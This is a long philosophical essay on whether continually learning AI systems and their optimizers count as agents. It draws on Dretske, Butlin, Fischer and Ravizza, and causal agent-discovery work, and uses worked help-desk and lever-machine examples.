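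An update between tokens can affect an action that is still under way. Tandon and colleagues' language model, which trains on its own output as it writes, updates four or five times while writing a 5,000-token report. These updates come early enough to change the rest of the report, but they train the model to predict text like what it has already written, not to correct it. If an early paragraph contains a wrong figure, the next gradient step will probably make that figure more likely to appear again.

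TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single hard problem, is closer to the driver. Its updates can't improve an attempt the model has already finished. But if we count the whole search for a faster program as one action, all 50 rounds of updates take place within it. Each round shifts the policy towards the attempts that scored best, so low scores can still change the direction of the search before it ends. On that description, the training code helps guide the search.

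Treating a month of refunds as one long action in the same way is less convincing. The updates would then happen within the action, but each rating applies to a single reply, and the help desk has no measure of how the month as a whole is going.

Even when an intervention steers an action, we can ask whose action it is. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* discusses another of Frankfurt's thought experiments, in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Di Nucci argues that if Black took over, Jones would be no more the agent than a policeman's baton is, and he quotes a similar doubt that Fischer raised in 1982. He also suggests that Black takes part even if Jones kills Smith unprompted, because Black can still correct or stop him. By the same reasoning, shop staff who can halt a long task partway through share in guiding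 it, even when they don't intervene.

An update in the middle of an answer is closer to a milder case that Di Nucci considers as an objection, in which Black grabs the steering wheel just long enough to direct the car to the right exit and Jones drives the rest of the way. Similarly, the training code changes the weights once and the policy writes the rest of the answer.

### Triggering and structuring causes

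In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske, unlike Frankfurt, treats learning history as important. He distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets off a response, from a structuring cause, which explains why the system responds to that trigger as it does. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. For the frozen help desk, the ticket triggers the refund and the month of training is the structuring cause.

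Dretske holds that behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin gives the conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in R-states.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Stich illustrates the idea with a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. The rat already has an internal state that indicates the light, but at first this state has no connection with pressing the bar. Conditioning connects the two because the state indicates the light. On Dretske's account, the state then counts as a belief, or at least a primitive one.

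A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with its environment, but its manufacturer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat did not learn the connection. Dretske makes a similar point about the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design could set up the same connection. Butlin answers that plants and thermostats would count as agents if learning were not required. He finds this answer unsatisfying by itself, and accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it.

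Dretske did not expect his account to cover machines. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial could come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, the forerunners of today's neural networks.

### When the structuring cause is still at work

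In the frozen help desk, the structuring cause lies entirely in the past, but in the learning help desk it is still operating while the agent replies. Suppose ticket 41 asks the learning agent for a late refund. The ticket triggers the reply, and the ratings on the first 40 tickets are among the reply's structuring causes. The agent grants the refund and receives a thumbs-up. That thumbs-up is an effect of reply 41, and it is also a structuring cause of reply 42 once the update rule has run.

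For any one reply, the structuring cause and the triggering cause are still distinct. But when an agent keeps learning while it acts, we can't assign structuring to a training period and triggering to a period of use, as we could with the frozen agent.

In test-time training, the same text can be both a triggering cause and a structuring cause. The opening of a document triggers the model's first predictions, and after a gradient step it is also a structuring cause of predictions on later pages. If a network layer takes a gradient step on each token and then processes that token with the updated weights, the token restructures the layer and triggers its output in a single operation. An analyst could then separate the two causes only in the equations.

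A common complaint about Dretske also applies less strongly to a learner. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics objected that he had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not how the state's content matters on each occasion. The article argues that his view can be extended to explain this. The same complaint applies to a frozen policy, because every refund it grants has the same training history. In the learner, refunds 41 and 42 have slightly different structuring causes, so the explanation is closer to the individual case. But it still explains only the probability of a refund, not the result of the random draw.

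### Learning that takes later effects into account

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning, on pictures that came with their correct labels. Some pattern of activity in the trained network correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the network learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet therefore satisfies all three conditions, but it would be odd to call it an agent, because it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing a goal.

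Butlin therefore adds a requirement: the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must have the function of increasing some form of feedback over a whole episode. Many reinforcement learning methods meet this requirement. One of them, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

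R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation.

Suppose a help desk agent must ask for an order number, which earns nothing, before it can solve the customer's problem, which earns 1. Both estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. In the first conversation, the estimate for asking stays at 0 and the estimate for solving the problem rises to 0.5. In the second, the difference for asking is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. Asking now has a positive estimate because it leads to a step that earns a reward, although it earns none itself.

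The single-logit help desk fails this test even though it learns from every ticket. It chooses between two complete replies, and each rating counts only toward the reply that received it. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several options yields the most reward while its situation stays the same. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. In live use the situation does change, since generous refunds attract more requests, but the update rule does not reward or penalize the system for that change.

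When a language model learns from ratings of whole replies, training can favour an opening sentence because of what it allows the model to write later. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and the rating covers the whole sequence. This works only within a reply. To learn to choose a reply for its effect on next week's tickets, an agent needs an update rule that assigns credit over a week, which running the optimizer during use does not provide.

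The model that trains on incoming text fails the test for a different reason. Its feedback is the word that came next, and the update is not based on how good the consequences of its outputs are. Butlin makes a similar point about language models that have only learned to predict text. Their outputs become inputs when the models are used, but this didn't happen during training, so they could not learn to exploit the effect.

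In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead using a model of their environment have a form of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung thinks this shows only that these systems can choose actions by calculating the value of possible outcomes. In his view, acting for reasons might also require a system to reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them.

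### What freezing does to an agent

Butlin thinks that whether an output is an action depends on how it came about, so a frozen policy with the right training history still acts. He therefore rejects the view that a system stops being an agent when it loses the ability to learn, though he sees some attraction in it. His account also implies that systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. If a suitable learner began with random replies, it would be less of an agent on day 3 than on day 30, although its update rule would be the same throughout.

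This emphasis on history means that two systems can behave identically but differ in agency. Suppose an engineer uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy the agent's reply to every ticket. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, because its learning process was insensitive to instrumental value. A tester could not tell the two apart by comparing their replies. Changing the consequences of their actions would not reveal a difference either while both stayed frozen, because neither would adapt. If the engineer then let both learn from live use by a suitable method, the copy would, by Butlin's reasoning, gradually become an agent too.

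This limits how much the account can help someone assess a deployed system. The account explains why a policy has its dispositions and helps identify which effects the learning process could have exploited, but it does not show who could stop a bad refund. Frankfurt's account addresses that question.

### Which mechanism to hold fixed

The central notion in Fischer and Ravizza's book on moral responsibility, *Responsibility and Control* (1998), is guidance control, which requires an action to come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine that there had been a good reason to act differently and ask what the mechanism would have done. The mechanism has to stay the same in the imagined case. Suppose a compulsive gambler would have stayed at home only if he had first completed therapy. That would not show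 that the compulsion responds to reasons, because the therapy would have replaced it with a different mechanism.

Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, argues that guidance control isn't sufficient for direct moral responsibility, meaning responsibility that doesn't derive from an earlier action. The guidance control test can still help locate control, even if it doesn't settle who deserves blame.

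When the policy is frozen, the snapshot is the natural candidate for the mechanism that guides the action. We can give it a ticket with a good reason to refuse, such as clear signs of fraud, and see whether its reply changes.

With a continual learner, we have to decide whether to hold the snapshot or the learning process fixed. Suppose again that the single-logit agent is at p = 0.9. The shop is losing money, which is a good reason to refuse late refunds, and an auditor would penalise each one the agent granted. If we hold the snapshot fixed, the reason makes no difference, and the agent still grants nine late requests in ten. If we hold the learning process fixed and imagine that the penalties had started earlier, the agent responds to the reason, but slowly. At the average step, p would have dropped to 0.5 after about 27 late requests, of which the agent would have granted about 20, and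 it would still be falling.

Conversely, the current snapshot can respond to a warning even though the learning process removes that response over time. Suppose the agent has a second logit for tickets that carry a fraud warning, and the current snapshot grants only one in ten of those. Fraudsters also click thumbs-up when they receive money, and refusing them earns 0. By the same arithmetic, p for these tickets would rise to 0.5 after about 27 of them, with only about six refunds.

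Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for what counts as the same mechanism and rely largely on intuition. For a single refund, it makes most sense to hold the snapshot fixed, because no later update can affect that reply. For a month of refunds, it is better to hold the learning process fixed, because no snapshot lasts the month. An assessor who tests the snapshot and then draws a conclusion about the month has switched mechanisms partway through the argument, as the gambler's friends would if they cited what he'd do after therapy.

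### Whose mechanism it is

Guidance control also requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing themselves as the source of their actions. Räz notes that ownership, on their account, depends on a person's history, and that they stress the role of learning in how children become responsible. He uses a less demanding notion of agency, which doesn't require a system to have reasons or intentions. He argues that agency requires control and that an agent has to acquire control by learning.

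Räz develops this thesis with Projective Simulation, a reinforcement learning model that stores experience as a network of linked memories. An observation starts a random walk through the network, the walk ends in an output, and rewards change the probabilities of the links. In one simple game, an attacker shows a left or right arrow and then moves one step in that direction. The model has to block the attack by moving to the same place, and it has to learn from rewards which move follows which arrow.

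In a 2015 paper that Räz discusses, Briegel and Müller propose that this model is an agent because the memory that generates its output comes from the model's own learning. They use the model to argue that agency is compatible with indeterminism. The path of each walk is random, but the probabilities come from what the model has learned. The same is true of the help desk.

Räz reports that Dennett describes this kind of learning as a gradual process in which designers hand control over to the system. Räz therefore separates properties that are up to the designers from those that may be up to the model. In the help desk, the logit may be up to the model because it comes from the agent's dealings with customers, while the step size, the update formula and the choice of reward are still up to the shop. Cursor's team used this designer's control when it rewrote Composer's reward, which the model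 had never acquired by learning, and later updates then changed the weights. A continual learner could therefore own the policy that selects its replies without owning the optimizer that keeps changing that policy.

A learning history may also be too weak a basis for ownership. Räz himself says that dependence on the past is not sufficient for control. Suppose a competitor floods the help desk with false ratings until it grants every late refund. The habit comes from the agent's own learning history, just as it would if the ratings were honest, so Briegel and Müller's criterion seems to make the mechanism the agent's own. Michael McKenna, whom Di Nucci quotes, holds that an action is not the agent's when reasons independent of her own rational machinery bring it about. On that view the competitor's ratings could undermine ownership, but someone would have to trace their source, because the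 update rule receives the same number for a false thumbs-up as for a real one.

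## Testing for agency by changing the consequences

Judging whether false ratings undermine ownership requires knowing where the help desk's habits came from, and records of that may not exist. An experimenter can instead change what a system's actions do and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it found that its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

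The definition suits continual learners because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which part of a system makes the decisions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it for AI systems as a functional notion of agency that doesn't involve consciousness.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

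0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

The model has three ordinary variables: the decision D, the position X and the reward U, which is 1 if the mouse finds the cheese. Each is paired with a mechanism that describes how it gets its value. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, p, and the mechanism of U is the cheese's usual place, q. An experimenter who picks up the mouse and puts it on the left changes X once, while altering the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four changes the mechanism of X.

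The method then works out which variables are decisions and what they are for:

1. The experimenter takes two variables, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. If it does, she draws an arrow between them. With p = 0.25, choosing right finds the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knows about the ice starts choosing left. That gives an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. Moving the cheese to the left gives another, from the mechanism of U.
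2. She separates ends from means by cutting a variable off from whatever depends on it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing depends on U, so the response to the cheese's location survives this step.
3. She cuts the decision off from its own effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location, and the response should disappear.
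4. An arrow that passes both of these checks is called terminal. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility, something the agent pursues for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility, and its position is neither a decision nor a utility. The third step excludes systems that react to a change for some other reason. If the mouse ran left only because slippery ice frightened it, it would still run left when its choice had no effect on where it ended up.

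The test assumes that the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suppose that it learns from repeated trials. A change to a mechanism stays in place throughout these trials, and the experimenter records the mouse's decision rule once learning has settled. A change to an ordinary variable affects only a single later trial, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. Their proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always choose the best available response, which a slow learner does not do while it is still learning.

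They derive a similar diagram for a bandit algorithm, the same type of learner as the single-logit help desk. In round 1 the algorithm picks an option and receives a reward, and both influence its policy in round 2. If an analyst leaves out the individual choice and reward and merges the two rounds, the diagram still has an arrow from the way rewards arise to the policy. In the help desk, that arrow exists because the update rule keeps running, and it disappears if the shop freezes the weights.

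### Thermostats, training runs and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, and so fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its creation process passes.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects. The resulting policy is generally not an agent, because after training it won't adapt to such a change. They find this result informative, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

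For a frozen system, this test favours the optimizer. If late refunds began to annoy customers, the frozen help desk would go on granting nine in ten, and only a new training run on the new ratings would produce a stricter policy. Butlin, who follows Dretske in requiring a history of learning, favours the policy instead. The two tests give different results for frozen policies because Butlin's depends on how the system came to respond as it does, while this one depends on whether it would now respond differently.

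The verdict is weaker evidence about control than it may seem, because it mainly concerns what produced a disposition. A training run that ended months ago cannot stop a refund being issued today. The further back an assessor traces the creation process, the more systems pass the test. In a discussion under zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum summary by the paper's first author, co-author Tom Everitt accepted that even a spinal reflex shows an "agentic decision by evolution", since humans who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes. He was interested in distinguishing such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without being designed, trained or evolved again. He expected humans to qualify and thought an ant probably wouldn't quite.

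### Two buttons with swapped effects

The phrase "in general" leaves room for frozen policies that do adapt. Consider three systems that each face two buttons. At first the left button pays 1 and the right button pays nothing, and each system presses left nine times in ten. Then an engineer secretly swaps the wiring. (The systems and all their numbers are invented.)

The first system is a frozen policy with no record of its earlier presses, so it keeps pressing left. The second is a language model with frozen weights. Its input contains a record of every press and payout from the current session, and this record starts empty in each new session. After a few failures, the model switches to the right button and then presses it nine times in ten.

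The third is an online learner that uses the help desk's update rule with a step size of 0.5. After the swap, pressing left earns nothing and so changes nothing. The system learns only when it happens to press right. At p = 0.9, where p is the probability of pressing left, the average change to the logit is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (0 − 1) = −0.045

If every update were the average size, p would reach 0.5 after about 27 presses and 0.1 after about 53. The table gives each system's probability of pressing left, assuming the session ends after 53 presses and the buttons stay swapped.

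| System | Before the swap | 5 presses after | 53 presses after | First press of the next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy without a record | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model that switches in context | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Online learner | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An experimenter who waited for five presses would conclude that only the second system was an agent. After 53 presses, she would conclude that the third was one too. If she looked only at the first press of each session, the second system would fail and the third would pass. She would also need a version of the mouse's third check, because a model that habitually switches buttons every few presses would look like a learner at first, but would keep switching even if neither button affected the payout.

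*Discovering Agents* reaches its single verdict by measuring behaviour after learning has settled, which hides these differences in speed. In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues from the same research group treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring its speed by making changes that last for different lengths of time. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They also point out that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. A frozen language model can therefore pass the test while the lesson stays in its input.

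### An agent within an agent

The second and third systems can be parts of one machine. Suppose the language model still switches in context, and an optimizer also updates its weights after each session. If the engineer swaps the buttons for a single session, the model adapts within a few presses, and the wiring is back to normal before the optimizer has changed anything. If the buttons stay swapped for hundreds of sessions, the optimizer trains the model to start each session with the right button. The model could not have made that change in context, because every session begins with an empty record.

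Over a single session, then, the policy with its current weights is an agent. Over hundreds of sessions, the combined system is also an agent, and it contains the first one. An assessor predicting what will happen when a button fails this afternoon should test the policy, but to predict the first press next month, she needs to include the optimizer in the test.

The outer agent can also create or remove the inner one. If the wiring stays the same for a year, switching after a couple of unlucky presses will usually reduce the model's reward. The optimizer may then train the model to keep pressing left whatever happens. The policy would then fail the test within a session, although the combined system would still pass over a longer period. Later updates can therefore remove a snapshot's ability to adapt in context, or restore it if the wiring becomes unreliable.

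The method of Kenton and colleagues would not produce this nesting by itself. It assigns decisions to agents according to the utilities those decisions serve, and here the policy and the optimizer both increase the payout. The same difficulty arises in one of the paper's examples, where a robot helps a person and both have the same utility. The method labels them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake that future work should correct.

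The method finds two agents in an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 for a refund and 0.3 for an explanation. The actor grants the refund, and the customer's reaction is worth 0.5. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, 0.8. The critic's utility is minus the squared error, −(0.5 − 0.8)² = −0.09. If customers start to react differently, the critic changes its predictions. The actor's rule changes only if the critic's rule does, because the actor responds only to the predictions.

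An analyst who leaves out these internal variables and includes only the action, the customer's state and the reward will find a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. They reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent and which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised as apparently reasonable. In that diagram, nothing seems to be trying to influence the customer, because the critic gains only from accurate predictions. But the complete system chooses actions for their effect on the customer, and a safety analysis of the critic alone would miss this. A similar mistake is possible with an optimizer and a policy.

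### Four properties and a choice of frame

Whether an analyst finds one agent or two depends on the variables in her model. Kenton and colleagues show that this choice can also change which variable is labeled a decision and which a utility. Suppose a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, and the thermometer's construction determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if she leaves out correctness instead.

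Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to agency as a whole. They take four properties from earlier work in philosophy and the study of complex systems, and argue that nobody can say whether a system has any of them without first making choices that together form a reference frame.

The first property is individuality, which means having a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. For a person holding a stick, the boundary might enclose only the person, or the person and the stick. For a neural network that learns from rewards, it might enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice of boundary matters because it can change quantities such as the best available policy.

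The second is being the source of one's own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not cause its own fall. Abel and colleagues make this distinction precise with the causal method of Kenton and colleagues, so it also depends on the choice of variables.

The third property is having a goal, but goals are too easy to attribute. An observer could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, or that a rock aims to roll downhill. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

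The last property is adaptivity, which means changing one's outputs in response to inputs in pursuit of the goal. An observer might equally call a frozen policy adaptive, because it gives different replies to different tickets, or fixed, because it always treats the same ticket the same way.

For the three button-pressing systems, most of the disagreement comes from where the observer draws the system's boundary. If she draws it around the online learner's weights at one moment, the optimizer is part of the environment that acts on the policy, and what remains inside can't adapt to the swap. If she includes the update rule, the system adapts after a few dozen presses. For the model that switches in context, the record of earlier presses can count either as its memory or as part of its input. If the record is input, the model is a fixed function that gives different answers to different texts.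 An analyst can describe even the online learner this way, as one unchanging policy that takes its entire history as input.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument. They do not formally define a frame or give a proof, and they consider both natural next steps. Their argument also depends on how strict the four conditions are, although they expect some form of frame-dependence to remain under any reasonable definition.

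### Whether frames make agency arbitrary

If an observer can turn an agent into a non-agent by redrawing a boundary, agency may seem to be a feature of the observer's description rather than of the system. Abel and colleagues invite this worry by calling the choices arbitrary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adds that the explanation leads to an infinite regress if an outside agent has to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. It criticises several approaches, including that of Kenton and colleagues, for modelling agents from the outside, because whether a system counts as an agent may then depend on the observer.

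Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, want to ground agency in the system itself. Their minimal agent is a chemical unit in which one process builds catalysts and another encloses them in a container, and each maintains the conditions the other needs. The unit produces its own boundary, and whether it persists doesn't depend on an observer. A reinforcement learning system, however, gets its goals from the engineer who writes its reward function, so none of the three button-pressing systems would be an agent in this sense. The observer has no choice to make under this definition, but she also can't use it to distinguish the frozen policy from the two systems that adapt.

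MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a frame, and their example makes this seem harmless. Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Both statements are true regardless of anyone's preferences, and the experiment has a definite result once the observer has specified the variables.

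Frames also differ in how well they predict. Suppose an observer watches ten presses by the online learner, about 53 presses after the swap, and sees nine on the right and one on the left. If her frame contains only the snapshot from before the swap, she expects left with probability 0.9 each time, so the probability of that exact sequence is 0.9 × 0.1⁹, or about one in a billion. If her frame includes the update rule, she expects left with probability of about 0.1, and the sequence has probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. The second probability is about 43 million times higher. For predicting only the next press, a simpler frame containing just the current snapshot would do as well as one that includes the optimizer.

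Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by predictive or explanatory power, following Dennett's view that we call something an agent when it is useful to do so. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a version of this idea into a calculation. Their observer compares two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while under an agent description the system has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer gives each kind a starting probability of one half and updates with Bayes' rule while watching the system. Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object moving on a grid among four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. An object that occasionally changed its goal could still count as an agent.

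Orseau and colleagues' approach can lead to the opposite conclusion about frozen policies. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a policy network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that there can be strong reason to describe an entirely reactive system as an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, and so may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also note that when a system has only one two-way choice, its behaviour is too simple for naming a goal to shorten the description.

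Predictive success settles many disputes about frames, but the observer still has to choose what to predict. In the forum discussion, Ryan Carey raised the practical objection that the causal test needs someone to decide beforehand which physical parts of a system count as its policy. Everitt replied that in a repeated game this division follows naturally from the ordinary variables, as it does for the bandit. That helps with the buttons, where every press is a new round, but less with an assistant that works on one long task, because the analyst has to decide where each round ends. zac_kenton expected a model with fewer variables to give the same answer about whether any agency is present, though not about how many agents there are. He had no results to confirm this.

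### When to call a policy an agent

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call whatever they train an agent. They already did so in 1995, long before today's large networks existed, so the term cannot be based on evidence about how those networks work. Some alignment researchers therefore advise calling a trained system a policy by default, and calling its computation agentic only if there is evidence that it plans, for example by searching ahead for ways to reach a goal it represents internally. Others prefer to keep the word "agent" and add that such an agent may be only a set of reactions to particular situations.

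The causal test supports the cautious default for the first button-pressing system, which was trained but cannot adapt to the swap. For other systems, the test and the default can conflict. A frozen chess program may search many moves ahead, which is good evidence of planning. But if its search relies on a fixed copy of the rules and someone changes how the knight moves, it will keep planning with the old rules and fail the test. The online learner passes the test even though it has only one adjustable number and does no planning.

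In assessing the risk of a frozen system, evidence of planning may matter more than a pass on the causal test, because a policy that searches for ways to reach a goal can find harmful ones even if it never adapts to a change in the rules. The test is more useful for a continual learner, because it helps show which changes in the world will alter the system's behaviour, and how soon. It doesn't show whether the adaptation involves planning. A reader of *Discovering Agents* on the forum LessWrong suggested "consequentialist" as a less loaded word for what the test detects, although that word could also suggest deliberate calculation.

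The word "policy" fits the button-pressing model during a single session. If an assessor also uses it for the combined system, she can easily assume that the snapshot she tested on Tuesday will still be choosing the buttons on Friday.

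## Whether the boundary is only a choice of description

Distinguishing Tuesday's snapshot from the combined system makes sense only if a learning system really has two parts. A sceptic can reply that a learner is one calculation, that "policy" and "optimizer" are an observer's labels for different stretches of it, and that there is no firm answer about which of them is in control.

### One mapping from history to action

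The argument needs only the two lines that describe the learning help desk:

1. The probability of each reply depends only on the current ticket, the current weights and the current memory.
2. The current weights and memory depend only on the previous weights and memory and on the last ticket, reply and reward.
3. The update rule, the starting weights and the starting memory stay fixed.
4. By 2 and 3, anyone who applies the rule repeatedly from the start can calculate the current weights and memory from the history alone, meaning all the tickets, replies and rewards so far.
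5. By 1 and 4, a single function, the same on day 30 as on day 1, takes the history and the current ticket and gives the probability of each reply.
6. A fixed function from what a system has received to what it does next is a policy.

The help desk therefore had one unchanging policy all along. In symbols,

λ(h, o) = π(· | o, m(h); θ(h))

where h is the history, and θ(h) and m(h) are the weights and memory that the update rule reaches by working through it. The weights change from ticket to ticket, but λ does not. For example, the single-logit agent grants a late refund with probability 0.62 after two late refunds that each earned a thumbs-up, and this was already true of it before its first customer wrote in.

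Steps 4 and 5 follow for any system that satisfies the first three premises, but real systems often don't satisfy premise 3. For example, Cursor's staff rewrote Composer's reward twice. The history also has to include everything that reaches the update rule. One user's sessions aren't enough to determine Composer's next edit, because other people's sessions have changed the weights too. The sceptic can add every user's sessions and the staff's decisions to the history, but her function then describes Cursor's whole operation, not just its software.

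Premise 6 is more contentious. The help desk doesn't use the history h itself, only the weights and memory that h produced, and many different histories could have produced the same ones. A learner small enough to describe completely makes it easier to judge whether this matters.

### A learner with one bit

Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. It repeats its last choice if the reward was 1 and switches if it was 0. This is a two-armed bandit problem with about the simplest learner that can respond to rewards.

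An engineer could describe the machine as an optimizer that changes a policy. The policy has one parameter, θ, and pulls the left lever when θ = 0 and the right lever when θ = 1. After each pull the optimizer applies this rule:

θ ← θ if r = 1

θ ← 1 − θ if r = 0

A colleague could describe the same machine as a policy with one bit of memory, m. The policy is a fixed program that pulls the lever m stands for, then writes back m if the lever paid and 1 − m if it did not. The table shows six rounds, from left to right.

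| Round | θ (or m) before | Lever | Payout | θ (or m) after | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | Left | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | Left | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | Right | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both descriptions produce this table and would agree on any other sequence of payouts, since they differ only in the letter they use for the bit. The last column gives the sceptic's λ, which is the rule of pulling left when the number of failures so far is even and right when it is odd. That description contains no parameter and no update.

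Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form that fits both descriptions. They split an agent into a summary of its history, a set of policies that act on the summary, and a learning rule that picks a policy for each history. If the lever machine's summary is blank, the available policies are "always left" and "always right", and the learning rule picks between them by counting failures. If the summary instead records whether the number of failures is odd or even, one policy is enough and the learning rule always picks it. The machine behaves the same way under either split, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one.

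The sceptic can agree with Bowling and Elelimy's further claim that continual learning leaves no difference between training and testing, because all past experience is training and all future experience is testing. The sceptic can also agree with them that researchers should judge a learner by how it behaves and stop treating a finished policy as the goal.

### Learning relative to a base set

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues start from the sceptic's picture, in which an agent is a function of its history, and ask what it could mean for such a function to learn. Their answer depends on a base set, any collection of agents the analyst chooses. A learning rule picks one member of the set for each history, and the agent does what that member would do. If some learning rule reproduces an agent exactly, the base set generates that agent, and the analyst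 can view the agent as searching through the set.

The search ends if, after some history that could occur, the agent behaves like one member of the base set whatever happens next. An agent is a continual learner relative to a base set if the set generates it and its search can never end in this way.

Suppose the base set for the lever machine is "always left" and "always right". If each lever sometimes fails to pay, another switch is always possible, so the machine is a continual learner. If the left lever always pays, the machine stays with it from the first time it tries it, so its search ends. If the levers can fail but the analyst adds "repeat if it paid, switch if it did not" to the base set, the machine matches that new member from its first pull. It is then no longer a continual learner, even though the machine itself has not changed.

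Conversely, a machine that ignores all its experience can count as a continual learner. Suppose a machine always pulls the left lever, and the base set has two members, one that pulls left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, and another that does the opposite. A rule that uses the first member in odd rounds and the second in even rounds pulls left every time. Neither member always pulls left by itself, so the search never ends and the machine qualifies.

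Abel and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that every agent has infinitely many base sets that generate it without containing it. They say the agent behaves only *as if* it were searching. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a later paper by Abel and colleagues, uses this theorem to support its claim that the same policy can count as adaptive or fixed.

Whether a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning also depends on the choice of base set. Abel and colleagues apply the term to a problem if all the best available agents are continual learners. Except in a limiting case, an analyst can turn such a problem into an ordinary one by adding the best agents to the base set. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an agent's search will ever end, though the answer is easy to find for a system as small as the lever machine.

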